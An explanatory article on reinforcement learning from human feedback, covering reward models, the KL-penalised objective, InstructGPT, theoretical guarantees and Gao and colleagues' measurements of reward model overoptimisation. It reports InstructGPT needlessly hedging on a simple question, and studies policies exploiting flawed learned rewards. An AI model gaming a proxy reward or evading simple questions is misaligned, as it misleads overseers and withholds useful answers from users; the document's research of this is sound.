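# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what theory explains, and why its effects are hard to predict

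## How a chat model is trained on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for turning a language model (a neural network that continues text) into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. People compare the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict their judgements. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the first model until the second network gives its answers high scores. Researchers developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. It became famous at the end of 2022 with ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way, and developers have used some version of it to train most leading chat models since then.

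Two formulas and a short loop are enough to describe the procedure. The people who run it choose the data, write the instructions for the judges and set the algorithm's parameters, but they cannot predict what the resulting model will be like and find out by testing it.

### From text predictor to assistant

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The reply was that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because a pumpkin is a strong magnet.

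GPT-3 is a base model, which means its developers had trained it only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text, mostly from the internet. That training favours likely continuations, which may or may not be true answers. Nathan Lambert, who has built several open chat models at the Allen Institute for AI, gives a newer example in his RLHF Book (2026). After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute, answers in two sentences and stops. The difference comes from post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after training it to predict text.

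Training usually starts with imitation. A person (a "labeller") writes a good answer to the pumpkin question, perhaps "The pumpkin would burst." This answer is hypothetical, but the outputs of GPT-3 above and of the finished model below are real. Developers collect thousands of such demonstrations and train the base model to predict them token by token, as it earlier predicted web pages. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model the form of an answer.

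Imitation is a limited way to train a model because a demonstration shows one acceptable answer but not which alternatives are nearly as good and which are terrible. A lower imitation loss also doesn't always mean that people like the model's answers more. Ouyang and colleagues found that after one pass through the demonstrations, their model was already getting worse at predicting unseen ones, but further passes raised its ratings from human judges, so they trained it for sixteen.

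### Turning verdicts into a score

In the next stage, people judge answers instead of writing them. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to the pumpkin question. Answer A might read "It would almost certainly smash the pumpkin to pieces", and answer B might read "That depends on the size of the pumpkin and the speed of the ball." A labeller marks one of the two as better, and the two answers with that verdict form a preference pair.

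Developers then train a reward model on many such pairs. They take a language model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together. To connect these numbers with the verdicts they use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

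$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the judge prefers A, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Only differences count, so the zero point is arbitrary; OpenAI placed it where the labellers' own demonstrations scored zero on average.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer the labeller chose. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores that answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. The correction to the network is also larger in the second case.

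This formula makes the substantial assumption that every answer has one strength and that people's disagreement is noise around it. If labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the formula requires that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It also gives the same result when labellers are divided as when they are indifferent. If half of them strongly want a blunt answer about the pumpkin and the other half strongly want a cautious one, the two answers get the same score, as they would if nobody cared.

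### The objective

The last stage does not involve the labellers. The algorithm draws a prompt, has the model generate an answer, scores it with the reward model, and changes the network's weights so that answers with better-than-expected scores become more probable. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. Early work usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can shift the model's probabilities.

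Researchers call the model under training the policy, written $\pi$, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The training aims at this quantity:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, $y$ is an answer, and $r(x,y)$ is its score. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. Maximising this term alone would push the policy towards the highest-scoring text, including text unlike anything a labeller saw, where the score may mean very little.

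The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. To compute it, one samples answers from the policy, divides each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averages the natural logarithm of that ratio. The result is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical. The penalty is $\beta$ times this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* to keep the policy from moving too far from the original model.

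OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02 for its 2022 models, which makes the penalty small. Making an answer a hundred times more likely than it was under the reference model lowers its score by only about 0.09 points. A full point of reward, the 73% advantage described above, offsets the penalty for a 50-nat increase in an answer's log-probability. Theorists can write the objective's exact optimum in closed form, but a training run only searches for it.

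### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT models, and their method became the template for the field. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose them with a screening test of whether they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers as the researchers did, how well they wrote replies to delicate prompts, and which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%).

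The datasets were small by present standards. About 13,000 prompts came with demonstrations, and labellers had written most of those prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 unlabelled customer prompts and generated 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt. While labelling the training data, labellers were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so it graded the models by a somewhat different standard from the one it had used to train them.

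Two labellers agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. Reward models, whose scores reinforcement learning maximises, predicted a labeller's verdict about as well as another labeller did. They matched 72.4% of verdicts from labellers whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of verdicts from other labellers. It is hard to tell from these data whether the disagreements reflect mistakes or real differences in taste because, to limit costs, only one labeller judged most comparisons.

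In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, although both models have 175 billion parameters. The figure was 71% when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt. Labellers also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain nothing absent from the source text, GPT-3 invented material in 41% of outputs and InstructGPT in 21%. A second group of labellers, who had contributed no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the models had learned more than the quirks of the original 40. The reinforcement learning run used under 2% of the computation needed to train GPT-3.

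Some effects of the training were discovered only by testing the trained models. The first runs did worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team tried to fix this with a larger $\beta$, which keeps the policy nearer to a model that had not yet lost those abilities, but the reward fell considerably and two of the reading tests never fully recovered. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the updates worked much better, though it did not remove the losses completely. The models also unexpectedly followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code, although over 96% of the training data was in English and code was rare.

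InstructGPT also had a recurring fault of hedging on simple questions. When asked the pumpkin question that GPT-3 had answered with magnetism, it replied that there was no way to predict accurately what would happen, listed the unpredictable factors, and only then conceded that the ball might obliterate the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging arose partly from their own instructions, which told labellers to reward "epistemic humility". Labellers may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess made after the event, and the paper reports no experiment testing whether the hedging disappears when the instruction is changed.

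### How practice has changed

By 2026, human labellers are only one source of judgements. In many pipelines, a strong language model compares the answers. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a written list of principles. A model criticises answers according to those principles and produces the preference pairs itself. Rubrics apply the same idea to a single task. A person or a model writes a list of weighted criteria for a prompt, a grading model checks the answer against each one, and the result becomes the reward.

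For some tasks, a program can check the response, so no judge is needed. The program might compare the result of a calculation with the known answer, or test whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, as the prompt required. Reinforcement learning on such checks is called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Chat products also collect judgements from their users, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by showing two answers side by side and recording which one the user picks.

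The amount of training data has grown too. Tülu 3, a training recipe that the Allen Institute documented openly in 2024, used about a million examples for imitation, most of them written by other models, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts whose responses could be checked automatically. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and added reward models for general preferences in a final stage that combined the two. Developers of the leading closed models repeat such stages over many rounds and have not published their full recipes.

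Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. According to a chapter summary from his publisher, Manning, hybrid pipelines send hard or sensitive cases to people and use AI for volume. The summary also warns that AI judges are inconsistent and tend to favour their own output. The objective keeps the same form when a rubric total or a passed test replaces $r(x,y)$, and the policy still moves towards whatever raises that number. But where nobody compares two answers, training no longer uses the Bradley-Terry model, which linked the number to a person's choice.

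### What a theory of the method could mean

A theory of RLHF might give a reason to use its objective, guarantee that training attains it, or predict how the resulting model will behave. A theorem can do one of these without doing the other two, so each theorem, experiment and product failure in the method's history has to be judged on all three separately.

Justifying the objective requires showing that a single score is the right thing to maximise. Part of the argument comes from the economics of the 1940s. The Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of one number. Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, a summary of another chapter of Lambert's book, treats the theorem as a justification for reward models and then points out how often its conditions fail. People's preferences can be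 circular, shift over time and depend on how an interface presents the options, so the justification holds to the extent that labellers' preferences meet the conditions. Combining the preferences of many people is a further obstacle, because impossibility results in social choice theory show that no method of doing so satisfies every reasonable demand of fairness.

A guarantee about training would limit how far the trained policy can be from the one the formula defines as best. PPO may end up some way from that best policy because it takes a finite number of steps, using a finite sample of answers, in a network with billions of weights. Reinforcement learning has proofs about reaching the optimum, but they assume a closed environment and a stable, well-specified reward. A score learned from the judgements of forty contractors is not that kind of reward.

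Of the three demands on a theory, prediction matters most to a developer, and meeting the other two does not provide it. Even if the objective were fully justified and the algorithm optimised it perfectly, the developer would still not know what the highest-scoring answers look like, because that depends on what particular people rewarded under particular instructions, and on how a network generalised their judgements to prompts they never saw. With a predictive theory, OpenAI could have known from the instruction sheet and the preference pairs alone that its model would be evasive about a pumpkin.

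## What has been proved about the method, and on what assumptions

An exact formula gives the best possible policy under the RLHF objective for any reference model, set of scores and $\beta$. Most theorems about the method build on this formula. They establish how accurately the scores can be estimated from comparisons and how good the resulting policy is, but their assumptions seldom hold in real training runs.

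### The ideal policy

Take a single prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. The policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. It then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

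The proof is short. Solving the formula for the score gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. If we put this into the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses the same identity to work out how much a policy loses when the scores it is based on are wrong. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits the formula to Peters and Schaal (2007) and to Go and colleagues (2023).

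Suppose the reference model gives a hedging answer to the pumpkin question 90% of the time and a blunt one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.9 and $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$, so the blunt answer's probability rises to about 45%. With $\beta = 0.5$, its weight is $0.1 \times e^4 \approx 5.5$ and its probability rises to about 86%. A policy that always gives the blunt answer gets a reward of 2 but diverges from the reference model by 2.3 nats. At $\beta = 1$, its reward minus the divergence penalty is −0.3, compared with 0.2 for the unchanged reference model and 0.49 for the ideal policy.

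With OpenAI's $\beta$ of 0.02, the exponent becomes 100, and the ideal policy gives the hedging answer about three times in $10^{43}$. Even weak preferences have large effects. If 60% of labellers prefer one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry model puts the two scores 0.41 apart, and the formula multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 600 million. A policy that initially gave both answers equally often would almost never give the one that 40% of labellers preferred.

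Kang points out that the ideal policy only reweights answers that the reference model could already give, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. This excludes very few answers, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, and a high score can outweigh it when $\beta$ is small. If all scores lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.02, Kang's bound allows an answer to become $e^{100}$ times more likely.

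Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real model, because it is a sum over all possible answers, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. Developers therefore have to search for a good policy by training.

### What comparisons reveal about the scores

The formula treats the scores as known, but developers have to estimate them from comparisons. Comparisons depend only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so they don't determine each prompt's zero point. Kang shows that shifting the zero point changes neither the ideal policy nor the top-ranked answer, so this particular ambiguity doesn't harm training. But it does mean that scores for different prompts can't be compared. A reward model could give 3 points to a poor answer about pumpkins and 1 point to an excellent answer about tax, and still fit every comparison perfectly.

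The same ambiguity makes it unnecessary to compute $Z$. In the expression for the score above, $\beta \log Z$ is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison between two of them. Rafailov and colleagues noticed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that developers can therefore write the probability of a labeller's choice in terms of the policy alone. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

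The size of a score difference is also easy to misread, because it reflects only how reliably people choose one answer over the other. A trivial improvement that 95% of labellers prefer raises the score by 3 points, while a vital one that only 60% prefer raises it by 0.41. If every labeller makes the same choice, no finite difference fits the data best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. Theorists add a small penalty on large scores to prevent this.

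### When labellers want different things

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a reward model learns when its input omits something that influences labellers' judgments, such as the labeller's identity, instructions or mood. They call this missing information hidden context.

They proved that the learned scores put answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers, the Borda count of $a$ is

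$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

This is the average chance that $a$ wins against an answer drawn at random. The proof assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited data in which all pairs appear equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers about the pumpkin in the order blunt, cautious, evasive, and the other 40% rank them cautious, evasive, blunt. The blunt answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The cautious answer beats the blunt one only 40% of the time but always beats the evasive one, so it averages 70%. The reward model therefore scores the cautious answer highest, although most labellers prefer the blunt one. If developers drop the evasive answer from the comparisons, the blunt answer scores highest.

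A ranking can therefore depend on which bad answers are in the dataset. InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers that OpenAI's own models had generated, so the choice of models helped determine which answers each one was compared with. The resulting comparisons were very different from the equally frequent pairs that the theorem assumes.

The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, citing the literature on voting. In the example, the 60% who like the blunt answer could pretend to find the cautious one worst. The cautious answer's average would then fall to 40%, and the blunt answer would win.

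Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for students from poor families. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from a paragraph about the grant and 20% gain 10. The paragraph is worth 1.2 units on average, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the reward model scores a response 1.39 points lower for including it. Now suppose the poorer students gain only 2 units. The average value falls to −0.4 and the chatbot should leave the paragraph out, but the comparisons stay the same. Any algorithm that uses only comparisons must give the same ranking in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always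 recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They also found that the two rankings agree, so the learned scores follow average value, if each labeller's deviation from the average is random noise, independent and identically distributed across answers. Momentary inattention might produce such noise, but a lasting taste for bluntness doesn't, because it raises the labeller's value for every blunt answer. Average value may not always be the better standard, though. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme feelings, which hurts the poorer students here but would protect users from a small group with extreme demands.

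The team tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic in which labellers judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on it and measured how often each one scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness labels made this mistake on 3.7% of jailbreaks, and the one trained only on helpfulness labels made it on 52.4%. The model trained on both, with no indication of which criterion each label reflected, made it on 25.1%.

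A modified reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer did better. When the researchers ranked answers by a value near the bottom of that range, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness dropped by only two points, to 66.2%. All these figures come from reward models ranking existing pairs of answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how a chat model trained on the scores would behave.

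### How many comparisons are enough

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, set disagreement aside by assuming that there is one true score and that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. They also assume that the true score is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the prompt and answer. The features, which could be the output of a pretrained network's second-to-last layer, are known and fixed, so only the weights have to be learned.

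Under these assumptions, if the compared pairs cover every direction in which the features can vary, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ after $n$ comparisons:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{M} + e^{-M}}$$

The error is the root-mean-square mistake in the score differences over the pairs in the dataset, $M$ is a limit on the size of any score, and $C$ is a constant. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The factor $\gamma$ appears because a comparison between two very unequal answers nearly always has the same result, so it gives little information about the exact gap between their scores.

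The bound is loose at realistic sizes. With 4,000 features, scores between −5 and 5, and InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts each counted as one comparison, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.35 and $1/\gamma$ is about 150. The bound is then roughly $52C$ points, but two scores can differ by at most 10 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless $C$ is tiny. The theorem also doesn't account for features changing during training, as they did when OpenAI trained the whole reward network.

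### Accurate scores, bad policy

Even a small error would not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible answers in which the guarantee above holds, but choosing the answer with the highest learned score gives, on average, at least 0.1 points less true reward than the best policy, however many comparisons the labellers make. Theorists call this shortfall the policy's regret.

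This is because the error is averaged over the training data, and optimisation changes how often the policy gives each answer. Suppose the reference model gives ordinary answers 99.9% of the time and a terrible one 0.1% of the time. The ordinary answers are worth 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The terrible answer is worth −5, but the reward model gives it +5. The average error on the reference model's answers is only 0.01 points, and if we test the reward model on random pairs of these answers, the terrible one appears in about one pair in 500. But the ideal policy for these scores gives the terrible answer 13% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 96% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. Optimisation can therefore make overrated answers common even when they are almost absent from the data used to check the reward model.

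Zhu and colleagues' remedy, called pessimism, is to score a policy by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data, instead of by the best estimate. Answers that labellers have rarely compared get a large deduction, so a policy scores well only if it favours answers that they have compared often. In the four-answer problem, the regret of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The general result also assumes coverage, which means that the comparisons include enough information about the kinds of answers the best policy would give.

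Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm is hard to run when the reward model is a neural network. They suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near text that the data cover. This is a reasonable justification for having a penalty, but the penalty only roughly approximates the algorithm, because it doesn't depend on what labellers have compared. In the example above, the penalty at $\beta = 0.5$ did almost nothing to stop the terrible answer.

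Kang reaches a much more optimistic conclusion for a weaker goal, which is only that the learned scores rank the right answer highest, whatever the probabilities of the other answers. In his setting, the expected regret on that measure falls exponentially with the number of comparisons $n$, whereas earlier bounds for recovering the whole ideal policy fall only as $1/n$.

The result assumes that the reward model can represent the true scores and that, for every prompt, the best answer scores higher than every other answer by at least a fixed margin. The second assumption is strong for language, where the second-best answer may differ from the best by a comma, and Kang suggests applying it only to candidate answers that users can tell apart. The exponential rate can also be slow. In the example, labellers can correct the terrible answer's score only after seeing it a few times, which takes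 thousands of comparisons.

### Why reinforcement learning helps at all

None of these theorems depends on reinforcement learning. They derive a policy from the scores and hold however that policy is found, although the choice of method matters in practice.

In *How RLHF actually works*, an Interconnects newsletter post written when DPO was new, Nathan Lambert wrote that until the week before, his answer to why RLHF works had been "no one knows." He then offered some partial explanations. One was that preference pairs include rejected answers, which imitation leaves out. He also suspected that reinforcement learning does well when training has to change the model gradually. The first point explains why preference data are useful, but not why reinforcement learning would beat DPO, which uses the same pairs.

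*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares offline methods such as DPO, which train the policy on a fixed set of pairs, with online methods, in which the policy generates new answers and a reward model scores them. Published comparisons usually favour the online methods. This is odd, because the reward model's only information about the labellers comes from the same pairs, and the new answers contain no human judgement. By the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, using a reward model can lose information about the labellers but can't add any.

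Swamy and colleagues first proved that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. The result holds if both optimisations are perfect and the reward models under consideration can express exactly the same scores as the policies, where a policy's score for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens.

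They then tried to reproduce those conditions in an experiment on summarising Reddit posts. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint of Pythia, a family of open models, and learned from the same human comparisons. The online and offline versions both used DPO as the optimiser, with the same settings. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the online version's summaries. One round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same human data.

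Several explanations did poorly in further tests:

- If online training helped by keeping the policy closer to the reference model, the gap should have vanished here, since both versions used the same penalty.
- Perhaps extra examples make the search easier even when they contain no new information, as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the results.
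- Reward models might make better use of varied data than policies do. The researchers trained everything on a narrow dataset, with summaries from a single model, and online training still improved on offline DPO.

Ordinary reward models predicted unseen verdicts better than scores built from a policy's log-probabilities, and were also better at picking good summaries from new samples. This only partly explains the gap, because it doesn't explain why two networks with the same starting point and the same data should differ.

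Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that judging is often simpler than writing. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding the route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model can learn the simple rule behind the labellers' choices. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple rule, whereas offline training searches all policies.

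The hypothesis fits all of these results, including the better predictions of ordinary reward models. Swamy and colleagues also tested whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This result is expected if judging is easy, but it doesn't measure how hard writing is. They say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others, and that the other factors may still contribute. The experiments cover one task and one family of fairly small models. Their theory also relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which they consider unreasonable for data pooled from many labellers.

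### From the ideal policy to a trained network

A real training run uses a limited set of prompts and stops after a limited number of updates. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, studied the effects of both limits. They kept the assumption of a linear reward and also assumed that the training prompts cover nearly all the relevant features, with the uncovered part shrinking as the number of prompts grows. They further assumed that the algorithm has access to the true reward, so the problems of learning scores from comparisons don't arise.

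They show that if training finds an exact optimum on the $n$ training prompts, the regret on new prompts shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This rate does not depend on the number of features, an advantage over the earlier bounds. Using a finite number of updates $T$ adds a second error, which shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ if every update uses all the prompts and as $T^{-1/8}$ if every update uses one prompt drawn at random. The second case is closer to practice.

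The second rate is very slow. The theorem guarantees that the error from unfinished training falls to the level of the error from limited prompts only after about $n^4$ updates. For the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used in the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, that is about $10^{18}$ updates, whereas OpenAI generated 256,000 answers in total. Real training may well need far fewer updates, because nobody has shown that $n^4$ are necessary. But a developer can't use the theorem to work out how close a run of ordinary length has come to that level of error.

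The guarantee also applies to the best checkpoint of the run, where the training objective is flattest. Finding it would require a pass over all the prompts after every update. Developers often keep the last checkpoint instead, and Li and colleagues note that guarantees for it usually need stronger assumptions.

The proof by Li and colleagues relies on the fact that, in the linear setting, training can't get stuck at a poor solution, because every point where the objective is flat is equally good. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks. The simulations that confirm the predicted rates use problems with 24 and 32 dimensions. Li and colleagues warn that relying on the bounds when human preferences are not linear could lead developers to underestimate alignment errors.

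With a real network, the final policy also depends on the learning rate, the order of the prompts and when the developers stop training, none of which appear in the formula for the ideal policy.

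## Optimising a learned reward too far: a measured law and its later derivation

Training that makes overrated answers common can lead to overoptimisation, in which the learned score, or proxy reward, keeps rising while the answers get worse according to the judgement it stands for. This is an example of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a reward model can be optimised against before this happens. They fitted two short formulas to the results, and one correctly predicted data they had not yet collected. Theorists have since derived part of this measured law, but not the decline in answer quality.

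### A reward model in place of the labellers

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive, because they must judge many new answers from a different policy for each point on the curve. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

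Next they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both scores, setting the starting policy's average to zero. One method was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n, in which the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n does not change the network's weights, but the selected answers have a different distribution from the policy's ordinary answers, so there is still a KL divergence between the two distributions.

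A short calculation gives that divergence. Rank all possible answers to a prompt by proxy score, and let $u$ be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, while the best of $n$ falls at $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

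This is 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 nats at $n = 60{,}000$, so sixty times as many samples add only 4.1 nats.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) explains that the formula is exact only if answers never tie and their scores vary continuously. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that otherwise it is an upper bound. In the earlier pumpkin example, the reference model gives the blunt answer 10% of the time, so the divergence can't exceed 2.3 nats however many answers the policy writes. The formula's error should be smaller for long answers, which rarely repeat.

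### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. These formulas fitted the gain over the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues write them as α and β, but their β is not the penalty weight of the RLHF objective.

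For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$, so the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$, where it is $a^2/4b$. It falls back to zero at $d = a/b$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b - b\log d$, so the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where it is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. It falls back to zero at $e$ times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried versions with a finite slope, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

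With the amount of data fixed, the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, $a$ could stay the same for all sizes while $b$ fell as the proxy grew. A developer could therefore measure a few small reward models and estimate the peak gold reward with a larger one.

The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than a smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a nearly identical gap between proxy and gold scores. The optimisation method made a much larger difference. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so an amount that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

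### A prediction made in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$. When they later extended the experiment to 60,000 samples per prompt, the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores, which could not have influenced their choice of its shape.

For example, with the invented coefficients $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks at $d = 2$, or about 150 samples. At 1,000 samples, $d$ is 2.43 and the gain is 5% below its peak, which could easily be mistaken for a plateau. At 60,000 samples, $d$ is 3.16 and the gain is a third below its peak.

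Gao and colleagues gave the reinforcement learning formula an easier test. They fitted it to the early part of each curve and used it to predict the rest, but they had chosen the formula after seeing such curves, partly because it extrapolated well.

### What did not fit

The proxy scores, which the algorithm maximises, were harder to model than the gold scores. They rose roughly in a straight line with $d$, but a straight line predicted later values badly, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula. The law therefore predicts the gold score at a given distance, but not the proxy score that a developer would see.

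More comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but the coefficients did not follow a clean trend with the amount of data, unlike with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one didn't help.

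In these experiments, adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold reward at that divergence. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, which stopping the run earlier would also have done. Of the paper's results, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the usual account of RLHF, in which the penalty guards against the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

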